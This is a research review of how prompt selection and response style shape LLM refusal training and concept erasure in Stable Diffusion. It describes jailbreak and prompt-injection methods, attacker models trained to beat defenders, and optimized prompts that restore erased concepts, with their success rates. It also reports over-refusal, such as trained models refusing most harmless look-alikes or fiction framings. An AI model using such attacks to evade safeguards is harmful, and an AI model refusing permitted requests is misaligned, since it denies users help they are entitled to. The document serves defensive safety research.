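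4. Remove the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the bare requests with the full reasoned responses.

The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training on datasets of two sizes. The smaller set had 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful examples, and the larger had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful ones. The table gives average attack success rates over four attack families not used in training: human-written jailbreaks, a fake cipher, requests in the past tense and persuasion.

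| Model and responses | 800 harmful prompts | 5,000 harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, short refusals | 57.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama 8B, reasoned refusals | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 70B, short refusals | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| Llama 70B, reasoned refusals | 32.6% | 15.3% |

Training on six times as many harmful prompts made little difference when the refusals were short. Training on 800 prompts with reasoned refusals worked far better than training on 5,000 with short ones. This is good evidence that the responses can matter more than the number of prompts. It is weaker evidence against the value of varied prompts, because the extra prompts were more plain requests from the same dataset. The experiment did not include training on short refusals to several kinds of jailbreak.

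Reasoning also had to affect the final answer. In a smaller experiment, 30% of the human-written jailbreaks succeeded against a model trained to reason without reflecting, about as many as against the refusal-trained model. Adding reflection cut this to 11%, and requiring the model to act on the safety score it gave its own reasoning cut it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, the model could give its reasoning a safety score of zero and still produce the harmful answer.

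Persuasion still worked 38% of the time on the best 70B model, and PAIR 58%. The researchers noticed that most successful PAIR prompts relied on invented roles, so at test time they added a guideline about roles before each request. PAIR then succeeded only 4% of the time on the 70B model trained to reason, but still 84% of the time on the one trained with short refusals. Evidently, only the reasoning model could use the guideline. But the researchers wrote it after studying the attacks, so they supplied some of the coverage that training had missed.

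STAR-1 helps check this explanation because it also trained models on the same prompts with the reasoning removed. Removing the reasoning lowered the rate of safe responses in three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points, with a loss of 36 points in the smallest model and five in the largest. Three ordinary chat models, however, did better without it. Training raised their average rate of safe responses from 82.4% to 93.1% with the reasoning and to 96.7% without it. On jailbreaks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model gave safe responses 87.2% of the time after training with the reasoning and 99.6% after training without it.

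So reasoned responses do not always transfer better. The chat models had already had safety training, and short refusals may have only strengthened their existing tendency to refuse. Wang, Qin and colleagues started mainly from base models, which had no such tendency. The chat models may also have become more cautious in general. This comparison used only harmful prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal. A developer choosing between more varied prompts and more careful responses should therefore test both on the model they plan to train, and include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the test set.

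## Refusal training on the prompts a model fails most often

A developer can also choose prompts by how often the model fails on them, rather than by subject or style. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta and colleagues did this with jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, then compared training on the jailbreaks the model failed on most often with training on a random selection. Their comparison is the closest so far to a controlled test of refusal training on prompts chosen this way.

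### Scoring each prompt by its failures

The procedure starts from the model that the developer wants to make safer.

1. Draw 5,000 harmful jailbreaks at random from the dataset.
2. Sample 64 responses to each one from the model.
3. Have three safety classifiers judge every response, and count it as harmful if at least two of them say so.
4. Give each prompt p a harmful rate,

hr(p) = (number of harmful responses to p) / 64.

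Suppose a model gives 64 responses to a role-play prompt. All three judges call 18 of them harmful, two judges call another 6 harmful, and only one judge calls another 5 harmful. Those last 5 don't count, so the harmful rate is 24/64, or 0.375.

Gupta and colleagues kept only the prompts with a rate above 0 and below 1. A prompt on which the model never fails has little to teach it, and a prompt on which it always fails leaves no safe response to train on. (The method has no outside source of good answers. For each remaining prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe responses at random and used it as the training target.)

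| Outcome over 64 responses | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never harmful | 2,607 prompts | 2,504 prompts |
| Always harmful | 5 | 8 |
| Sometimes harmful (the eligible pool) | 2,388 | 2,488 |

Most prompts in the pool rarely elicit harmful responses. On the 8B model, 31% have a harmful rate below 5%, and only 10% have a rate of 60% or more. Measuring these rates takes 320,000 responses and 960,000 judgements per model.

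### Hardest half against random half

The researchers built five training sets for each model.

| Training set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest half | The half of the pool with the highest harmful rates | None |
| Random half | A random half of the pool | None |
| Control | None | Ordinary requests |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | As in the hardest half | One benign look-alike for each harmful prompt |
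| Random half with look-alikes | As in the random half | The same look-alikes, in the same positions |

The look-alikes are the disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The researchers sampled four responses to each request, discarded the request if all four were refusals, and otherwise trained on a response that was not a refusal.

The two halves are the same size, come from the same pool, and have the same response to any prompt they share. Any difference between the trained models should therefore come from which prompts they saw, apart from the effect of training order.

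The hardest half and the random half differ less than their names suggest. On the 8B model, the hardest half includes prompts with harmful rates as low as about 9%. About half of the prompts in the hardest half are also in the random half by chance. Judging by the published distribution, the model failed roughly 40% of the time on the average prompt in the hardest half and 20% in the random half.

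Both halves also contain only prompts on which the model failed at least once, whereas a random sample of all 5,000 original jailbreaks would consist mostly of prompts on which it never failed. The experiment therefore compares heavy and light mining for failures, and gives little evidence about how either compares with coverage training.

### What the selection changed

The table gives results on WildJailbreak's own test prompts.

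| Training set | 8B: attacks that succeed | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: attacks that succeed | 3B: look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untreated model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

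Without look-alikes in the training set, selection made almost no difference. Training on either half stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also taught the model to refuse most things that resemble a jailbreak. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose too, from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% for the 3B model. The control models, which trained only on ordinary requests, changed far less, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the increase.

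Adding look-alikes greatly reduced over-refusal but allowed some more attacks to succeed. With look-alikes included, selection did matter. Training on the hardest half instead of a random half lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points on both models, a reduction of 35% to 50%. But it also raised the refusal rate on look-alikes, by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half teach finer distinctions, but they did not test this explanation.

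The 3-point difference comes from one training run per condition, so some of it may be luck. These figures can drift even without attacks in the training run. In the 3B model's control run, which had none, the attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% by the halfway point, then rose to 15.7% by the end. The selection effect is more believable because it has the same direction on both models and on a second set of attacks, from the WildGuardMix dataset.

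### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

A model can resist more attacks because it has become better at telling them from harmless prompts, or because it now refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. (This is a different Gupta.) Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

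d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means that the model is readier to refuse, whatever the prompt.

The same formulas apply to the hardness experiment if H is the share of attacks that failed. The 8B model trained on the random half with look-alikes had H = 0.921 and F = 0.300, so z(H) = 1.41 and z(F) = −0.52, which gives d′ = 1.94 and c = −0.44. These values are approximate, because some attacks fail when the model gives a harmless answer rather than a refusal.

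| Training set | 8B: d′ | 8B: c | 3B: d′ | 3B: c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untreated model) | 1.96 | −0.22 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Hardest half | 1.05 | −1.51 | 1.01 | −1.79 |
| Random half | 1.07 | −1.33 | 1.00 | −1.87 |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 1.66 | −0.81 | 1.41 | −1.12 |
| Random half with look-alikes | 1.94 | −0.44 | 1.43 | −0.78 |

Choosing the hardest prompts did not improve discrimination by this measure. With look-alikes in the training set, d′ was lower for the hardest half on the 8B model and about equal on the 3B model, while c was clearly lower on both. No trained model separated attacks from look-alikes better than the original model had. Training made the models more cautious, and including look-alikes partly reversed this.

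The formulas assume a particular shape for the trade-off between the two kinds of error. A cruder calculation without that assumption gives a result slightly more favourable to mining. Suppose a developer has both of the random-half 8B models and sends 39% of prompts, chosen at random, to the one trained without look-alikes. Together the two models would refuse 49% of look-alikes, the same as the hardest-half model trained with look-alikes, and 6.0% of attacks would succeed, compared with 5.1% for the hardest-half model. Equalising over-refusal therefore reduces the hardest-half model's advantage from 2.8 points to 0.9. For the 3B model, the same calculation reduces it from 3.4 points to 1.3.

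Simply making the model refuse more often can give about two-thirds of the benefit of training on the hardest half of the prompts. The remaining third is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Instructions seem to have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything risky. The prompts changed the models' readiness to refuse much more than their ability to tell which requests to refuse, and more detailed instructions did not reliably improve that ability.

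### How far the result reaches

Dropping the prompts that always succeed removes the strongest triggers, but that hardly matters in this experiment because there were only 5 of them on one model and 8 on the other. It would matter for a developer who starts from a model with little safety training or uses stronger attacks. Gupta and colleagues propose having a safer model write the missing responses and the target model reword them.

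A bigger limitation is that the main test uses the same source as the training data. The test prompts are new, but the same tactics produced them, so the result is better evidence about new examples of familiar attacks than about new attack families. On WildGuardMix, the 8B model gained almost nothing from training with look-alikes. Attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half, and 4.4% after training on the random half. The 3B model improved, from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

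A third test set, ClearHarm, contains plainly harmful requests. The models trained with look-alikes complied with at most 1.7% of them, whichever half they were trained on, so this test set can't distinguish between the two halves.

Both models are small and belong to the Llama 3 family. The researchers also chose to compare halves, rather than thirds or quarters, after seeing how the harmful rates were distributed. They reasoned that most prompts in the easier half elicit harmful responses at most 3 times in 64, and so add little. This is sensible, but a sharper contrast, such as the hardest tenth against a random tenth, might have given a different result.

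Some evidence from reasoning models suggests that careful selection can at least reduce the amount of training data needed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a selection method called Cliff-as-a-judge to pick 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, and got safety comparable to training on all of them. Picking unsafe cases by keyword took 21,566 examples to reach a similar level, and picking them with a safety classifier took 5,616. However, the comparison did not include 700 randomly chosen examples. Small random sets can work well in refusal training, so the selection method may explain less of the saving than it seems to.

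### Letting an attacker write the training prompts

In principle, an attacker model that keeps writing new prompts can find failures that a fixed pool of prompts misses, and can continue to find them as the model being trained changes.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would answer them. They gave it no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how specific and convincing the answer was, and was zero for a refusal. The other measured how fully the answer met the original request. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give a reward of 0.63. If the rewritten request drifts to a harmless subject and gets an equally convincing answer, the second score might be 0.1, and the reward falls to 0.07. Adding the scores would have rewarded drifting much more.

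The researchers then trained the Llama model on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had fooled it. After reinforcement learning, it refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. Finally, they fine-tuned it on its best refusals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary harmless instructions. When the model never refused a prompt, another model wrote the refusal, so the prompts it failed most often stayed in the training set.

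The control was a second copy of the model, trained the same way except that its attack prompts came from PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. The test used five methods: PAIR itself, a tree search over rewrites, a genetic algorithm, persuasion, and translation into languages such as Zulu. The average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% after training on the attacker's rewrites and by 28.6% after training on PAIR prompts. The PAIR-trained model did worse overall, despite the advantage of being tested on PAIR, because its gains against the other four methods were smaller.

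This is good evidence that the source of mined prompts affects transfer, but it doesn't compare mining with coverage because both training sets consisted of attacks. The transfer was also uneven. Harmfulness under PAIR fell by only 20% to 28%, and translated requests from one of the two test sets became somewhat more successful.

Over-refusal was severe but didn't show up on everyday requests. The model refused none of 100 such requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, and only 8% of those set in a game or a story. Liu and colleagues found that the same Llama model answered 92.4% of the harmless XSTest questions without extra training. The attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, so the target model learned to treat fiction as a sign of harm. The harmless half of the fine-tuning data consisted of everyday instructions, which don't correct this. Gupta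 and colleagues chose harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts over ordinary requests for this reason.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Liu and colleagues had one model play both attacker and defender, and they give a theoretical argument for letting both sides learn. Let r be a judge's score for the defender's response, negative if the response is unsafe and zero if it is a bare refusal. The attacker is trained to lower r and the defender to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

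1. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so at equilibrium its expected score is at least zero.
2. Suppose that some prompt still got a response with a negative expected score. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and push the score below zero.
3. The attacker would gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

The guarantee covers every prompt, including those that never appeared in training. But it holds only at the equilibrium, which real training does not reach exactly, and only to the extent that the judge is accurate.

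The control is a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversation, to preserve its quality.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak look-alikes answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
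| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks for two of the three attack sets, but no better for the third, the "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts. The defender trained on fixed attacks reached near-perfect scores on its training prompts early on, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

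Over-refusal stayed low, unlike in the hardness experiment. On the WildJailbreak columns, d′ rises from about 1.8 for the untreated model to 2.2 for both trained versions, so training on attacks can improve discrimination when the reward penalises needless refusals. The further gain from self-play seems to be mostly a shift in threshold. These values are uncertain because they depend on a few refused look-alikes, and without the conversation practice d′ was slightly higher for self-play (2.3 against 2.1).

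Attackers that adapt to their target remained a problem. PAIR's success rate on the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but self-play had trained only on single prompts, and an attack that plans over several turns of conversation still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Self-play probably helps partly because it makes the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

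OpenAI used this approach on a far larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker mainly to write prompt injections. These are instructions planted in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take over its task. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injection and finishing the original task, so refusing the task earns no reward. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

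A smaller controlled experiment compared three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out attacks on the defender and refine them, and one that learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out injections and ended up most robust. This supports continued mining over mining with an attacker that never improves.

The researchers then used the attacker's prompts in training GPT-5.6. In scenarios held out from training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 competition. Earlier OpenAI models did worse, but they differ from GPT-5.6 in many ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's prompts.

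Training on weaker attacks, rather than on the hardest prompts, can still transfer to stronger attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 came to resist more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. No version of the model was trained on the stronger half, so whether that would have transferred better is unknown. Even the weaker half came from an attacker that had learned to beat several generations of OpenAI's models.

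## Erasing a concept from an image generator by name, by paraphrase or by optimized prompt

Concept erasure aims to stop an image generator from drawing a particular thing, such as nudity or guns. The simplest choice is to train on the concept's name, and the alternatives are varied descriptions or inputs found by search. Most experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, and a few vary only the training inputs.

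### How a prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a network predicts which part of the current picture is noise, and the model removes some of it. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, this network is called the U-Net. The prompt reaches it through a text encoder, a second network that turns the words into embeddings, or lists of numbers.

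Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, describe how the two networks connect. Each patch of the picture produces a query Q. Each text embedding e produces a key K = W_K e and a value V = W_V e, where W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The patch then receives

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

which is an average of the values, with the most weight on embeddings whose keys match the patch's query (d is the length of a key). This step is called cross-attention.

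The model also exaggerates the prompt's effect. It predicts the noise once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅, and then uses

ε(∅) + α [ε(y) − ε(∅)],

where α sets the strength. Suppose that one number in the prediction is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". If α = 3, the model uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

### The training input and its replacement

An erasure method needs a training input, usually a prompt for the concept, and a replacement, which is what the model should do when it gets that input. Two methods can share one of these and differ in the other.

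ESD (erased stable diffusion) trains on the concept's name, c. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give its replacement as

ε₀(∅) − η [ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)],

where ε₀ is the prediction of the original model. This is the formula for exaggerating a prompt with the sign reversed. In the example above, with η = 1, the erased model should predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when it reads "nudity". If η were zero, it would treat the name like an empty prompt. A positive η pushes it further, away from the concept.

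UCE (unified concept editing) edits the cross-attention matrices in a single calculation. It picks the new matrix W′ that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖W′eᵢ − Wtᵢ‖² + ρ Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖².

Here eᵢ is the embedding of a training input, tᵢ is the embedding of its replacement, and pⱼ is the embedding of unrelated text whose effect should stay the same. A larger ρ protects the unrelated text more. A typical edit makes the word "nudity" act like empty text.

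Other methods replace "grumpy cat" with "cat", or nudity with "a person wearing clothes". The choice of replacement affects how much erasure damages other pictures.

### Training on the name alone

Training on the concept's name is the closest of these choices to strongest-trigger training, although researchers use the name because it is obvious and don't measure whether it elicits the concept most strongly. Training on the name usually works for ordinary prompts. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested ESD on several concepts, first with ordinary prompts and then with UnlearnDiffAtk. This attack adds a few tokens to the start of each prompt and optimizes them until the erased model draws the concept.

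| Concept | Original model, ordinary prompts | After ESD, ordinary prompts | After ESD, optimized prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 92% | 14% | 80% |
| Van Gogh's style | 80% | 4% | 36% |
| Church | 86% | 16% | 68% |
| Parachute | 86% | 6% | 60% |
| Tench (a fish) | 78% | 0% | 42% |

ESD removed the tench from every picture generated from an ordinary prompt, but the attack brought it back in 42% of cases. For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 96% of the time against UCE and 36% against ESD.

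Paraphrases can get past erasure without any optimization. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, point out that a model that no longer draws cars may still draw jeeps. Methods such as UCE weaken the link between certain words and the picture, but the edit doesn't teach the model that a jeep is a kind of car. To test for this, Huang and colleagues erased ten everyday objects by name and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts for each. One prompt for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber flying over a desert without using the word. A test that only repeats "a photo of an airplane" would miss such failures.

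Attack success rates for these methods vary so much between papers that they are hard to compare. On attacks from MMA-Diffusion, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 58.5% for ESD and 30.8% for UCE. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, found 45.6% for ESD and 75.5% for UCE, which reverses the ranking. Both teams used the NudeNet nudity detector at the same threshold.

The detector, NudeNet, can overcount nudity. When Farashah and colleagues ran these attacks on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, with nothing erased, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures. A second model, which judges whole pictures against a safety policy, flagged 11.5% of the same pictures. Many of the pictures that NudeNet flagged after erasure showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

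### Adding synonyms and sentence templates

TRCE starts with a UCE-style edit but trains on far more than one name. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o list 20 synonyms for sexual content and put each into 15 sentence templates, for 300 prompts. Each prompt's replacement was a similar prompt with a safe concept. None of the training prompts came from an attack, so testing on the four sets of optimized prompts measures transfer.

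They then varied the number of synonyms and the number of templates separately. They normalized the calculation so that a longer list would not make the edit stronger merely by adding terms to the sum. FID measures how much the edited model's pictures of unrelated things differ from the original model's, so lower is better.

| Training prompts | User prompts that produce nudity | Optimized prompts that produce nudity | FID |
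| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 synonym | 19.9% | 57.4% | 10.90 |
| 2 synonyms | 19.8% | 48.1% | 11.06 |
| 5 synonyms | 14.6% | 30.9% | 11.17 |
| 10 synonyms | 10.9% | 21.7% | 11.58 |
| 20 synonyms | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.94 |
| 50 synonyms | 5.8% | 7.5% | 12.74 |
| 1 template | 25.0% | 50.9% | 10.57 |
| 2 templates | 22.7% | 45.1% | 10.73 |
| 5 templates | 16.7% | 32.3% | 11.18 |
| 10 templates | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.49 |
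| 15 templates | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.94 |
| 30 templates | 5.5% | 9.8% | 12.34 |

The optimized prompts succeeded about 70% of the time on the original model, so using one synonym in many templates achieved little, as did using many synonyms in one template. The edit needed variety in both synonyms and templates. Adding templates beyond about 15 brought no further benefit. Going from 20 to 50 synonyms slightly reduced the success of optimized prompts, but results on ordinary user prompts did not improve and picture quality fell.

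Image quality falls along with the attack success rate, so some of the improvement could come from a heavier edit rather than from better coverage. Chen and colleagues also varied the preservation weight, ρ, which allows a comparison at nearly equal quality. With 20 synonyms and twice the usual weight, optimized prompts succeeded 13.5% of the time at an FID of 11.57. With 10 synonyms and the usual weight, they succeeded 21.7% of the time at an FID of 11.58. The second ten synonyms therefore improved erasure without reducing image quality.

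The same check gives less support for going from 20 synonyms to 50. With 20 synonyms and half the usual weight, optimized prompts succeeded 6.9% of the time at an FID of 12.82, close to the results with 50 synonyms, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better. A developer who already has 20 synonyms can get about the same result by lowering ρ.

### Which part of the prompt carries the concept

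Variety helps less if the method trains on the wrong part of the prompt. The text encoder produces embeddings for each word and for the end of the text. In CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the end-of-text embedding is the one that can reflect the whole prompt.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "a photo of woman without clothes", in which no single word means nudity. When they stopped the U-Net from attending to any of the end-of-text embeddings, it drew a clothed woman. When they left one or two of these embeddings in place, the nudity came back.

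When the TRCE edit was trained on the embedding of the concept's keyword, optimized prompts still succeeded 53.1% of the time. Training it on the end-of-text embedding instead reduced this to 9.8%, with similar picture quality. UCE-style keyword editing therefore has a weakness against optimized prompts that adding more keywords may not fix.

Farashah and colleagues found much the same with a different method that trains the text encoder. When they trained only on the words that carried the concept in each prompt, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% when they trained on every word. In the prompt "a nude woman in a forest", the embeddings of "woman" and "forest" also carry some of the meaning of "nude", and the network that generates the image can still use that meaning.

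### Broader prompts can erase the neighbours too

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, blend training prompts instead of using them one at a time. Their method, TICoE, has a language model write a bank of prompts for the concept, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". At each training step it draws random weights that are never negative and add up to 1, then trains on the weighted average of the prompts' embeddings,

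e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the input lies between the two kinds of church, closer to the first. Restricting the weights keeps the blend among the original prompts, where it should still mean "church". The method also trains on generated pictures of the concept.

They varied the size of the bank while erasing guns. Without the blending, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time.

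| Prompts in the bank | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 31.16 |
| 20 | 12% | 29.46 |
| 40 | 20% | 30.92 |
| 50 | 22% | 30.98 |

As in the TRCE result, most of the gain comes from the first 20 or so prompts. The apparent decline after that is weak evidence that larger banks are harmful, because the test set was probably small. The published rates move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so 12% and 20% would be 6 and 10 successes. The method's default settings also reached 2%, far below any row in the table, so either something besides the bank's size matters or the results vary a lot between runs.

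In a more useful experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same bank of gun prompts to several existing methods. Besides ESD and UCE, these included SPM, which trains a small add-on to the model, and FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which trains the model to pay less attention to the concept's words. They also scored how well each model could still draw related objects, such as a camera, which resembles a gun in shape and in how people hold it. The preservation score for this test appears to be the one for cameras, and the table is based on that assumption.

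| Method | Attacks succeed, usual inputs | Attacks succeed, shared bank | Cameras preserved, usual inputs | Cameras preserved, shared bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 20% | 20% | 68% | 60% |
| UCE | 36% | 20% | 87% | 40% |
| SPM | 60% | 44% | 86% | 63% |
| FMN | 64% | 62% | 86% | 86% |

The broader prompts made UCE and SPM more resistant to attack, but UCE lost more than half of its ability to draw cameras. ESD became no safer and drew cameras slightly less well. FMN hardly changed. So the value of broader prompts depends on the erasure method, and a method with no good way of protecting related concepts may erase more of them along with the target.

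If erasing guns from an image generator also removes cameras, that is the image version of over-refusal. The usual quality measures often miss it because they use a general collection of captions, few of which describe anything close to the erased concept. For instance, when UCE erased tench, its preservation score for goldfish fell to 60%, from 98% in the original model, but its general quality scores would not show this. A developer who erases a concept should therefore also test the harmless concepts most similar to it.

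### Searching for inputs that bring the concept back

Mined training searches for inputs that still make the erased model generate the concept. It uses the min-max idea from adversarial training of image classifiers and alternates between two stages, which Yin and colleagues describe as follows.

1. Take a picture of the concept from the original model and add noise n to it, which gives x. Then search for a text embedding c that helps the partly erased model predict the noise, by minimizing ‖n − ε(x, c)‖². If c helps the model to restore a picture of a church, the model still associates c with churches.
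2. Train the model to erase the concept when it receives c. Then return to the first stage and search again.

The search adjusts the numbers in the embedding directly, so c need not correspond to any words that a user could type.

Zhang and colleagues add this loop to ESD in their method, AdvUnlearn. They first applied it to the U-Net, which ordinary ESD also trains, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly.

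| Training of the U-Net to erase nudity | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD on the name | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD on mined embeddings | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| ESD on mined embeddings, with retained prompts | 64.8% | 19.88 |

Mining cut the attack rate by 30 points but badly damaged ordinary pictures. To limit the damage, the researchers added 243 harmless "retained prompts", such as "a photo of" some object, and penalized the model for changing its response to them. Picture quality mostly recovered, but the attack rate rose to within 9 points of plain ESD. Most of the gain from mining in the U-Net therefore seems to have come from weakening the model's general ability to draw.

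The quality of the search also matters. When AdvUnlearn trained the text encoder instead, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 21.1% of the time after training with 30 search steps per round, compared with 28.9% after training with one. The longer search took six times as long per round, but the pictures were slightly better, so the improvement in this case did not come just from a heavier edit.

Measuring the loss properly means averaging it over many noise levels, which is slow, so existing methods use only one or a few when they search for an embedding. Yin and colleagues showed that the embeddings found this way produce pictures further from the target concept. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the fast search but adds a penalty when the embedding differs too much in meaning from the concept's name.

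UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the erased model 73.9% of the time without this penalty, 12.7% with a moderate penalty and 37.3% with a strong one. Presumably a search without the penalty finds embeddings that have little to do with nudity, while a search with a strong penalty stays too close to the name. The moderate penalty also damaged other pictures the most, so part of its advantage again comes from a heavier edit.

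The number of mined embeddings mattered far less. S-GRACE runs four rounds and normally trains on 8 embeddings in each. Doubling this to 16 lowered the attack rate from 12.7% to 12.0%, or one fewer successful attack among 142 prompts, and raised FID from 15.01 to 15.96. According to the researchers, the additional embeddings cover more of the target concept but also distort more of the surrounding concepts.

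A search can also fail to find the concept. S-GRACE worked poorly on violence and illegal activity, where attacks and ordinary prompts combined still succeeded 22.5% and 50.7% of the time. In both cases, pictures generated from the mined embeddings did not look like the concept in any round. The later embeddings for churches and Van Gogh's style also failed to produce the concept, but this was because the first two rounds had almost erased it. Checking the first-round pictures can distinguish a failed search from successful erasure.

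### Mined training and unfamiliar attacks

Each method mines its training inputs with its own search, so testing it with a different attack shows how far the training transfers. CCE (circumventing concept erasure) learns a new embedding from pictures of the concept and inserts it into the prompt. This requires access to the model's embeddings, so it mainly threatens models that people can download. STEREO, another mined method, uses this kind of attack in its training loop. Yin and colleagues report these results for nudity.

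| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompting4Debugging | CCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 57.8% |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 59.9% |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 5.6% |

STEREO resists CCE about ten times as well as AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do, but it is the weakest of the three against UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging, which both optimize extra tokens in the prompt. The searches that AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE use resemble those two attacks. The methods differ in other ways too, but the results are what we would expect if training on mined inputs protects best against attacks that resemble the search that found them. Yin and colleagues give a related explanation, that CCE does far more computation than S-GRACE's quick search and so finds embeddings that represent the concept better.

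Zhang and colleagues found the same gap for AdvUnlearn on all six concepts they tested. After they erased garbage trucks, for instance, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8% of the time and CCE 44%. Two attacks that build the entire prompt from real tokens hardly worked. A developer whose users can send only text therefore faces less risk than these CCE figures suggest.

### Fifty ordinary prompts

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) does without both mining and a fixed replacement. Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts that describe nudity, and five harmless anchor prompts for each. The anchors for "topless woman in garden", for example, include "woman in floral summer dress in garden". They then trained two networks against each other:

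1. A small classifier learns to tell the embeddings of the nudity prompts from those of the anchors.
2. The text encoder learns to produce embeddings that fool the classifier, while a second term in its loss keeps the anchors' embeddings close to the original ones.

Although the classifier acts as an adversary, all the training inputs are ordinary prompts rather than attacks, so this is coverage training. Training takes about 5 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

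The researchers tested several methods on prompts that three attack tools had generated.

| Method | Training inputs | Average attack success | FID | Match between picture and prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | None | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| UCE | The name | 43.4% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | The name | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
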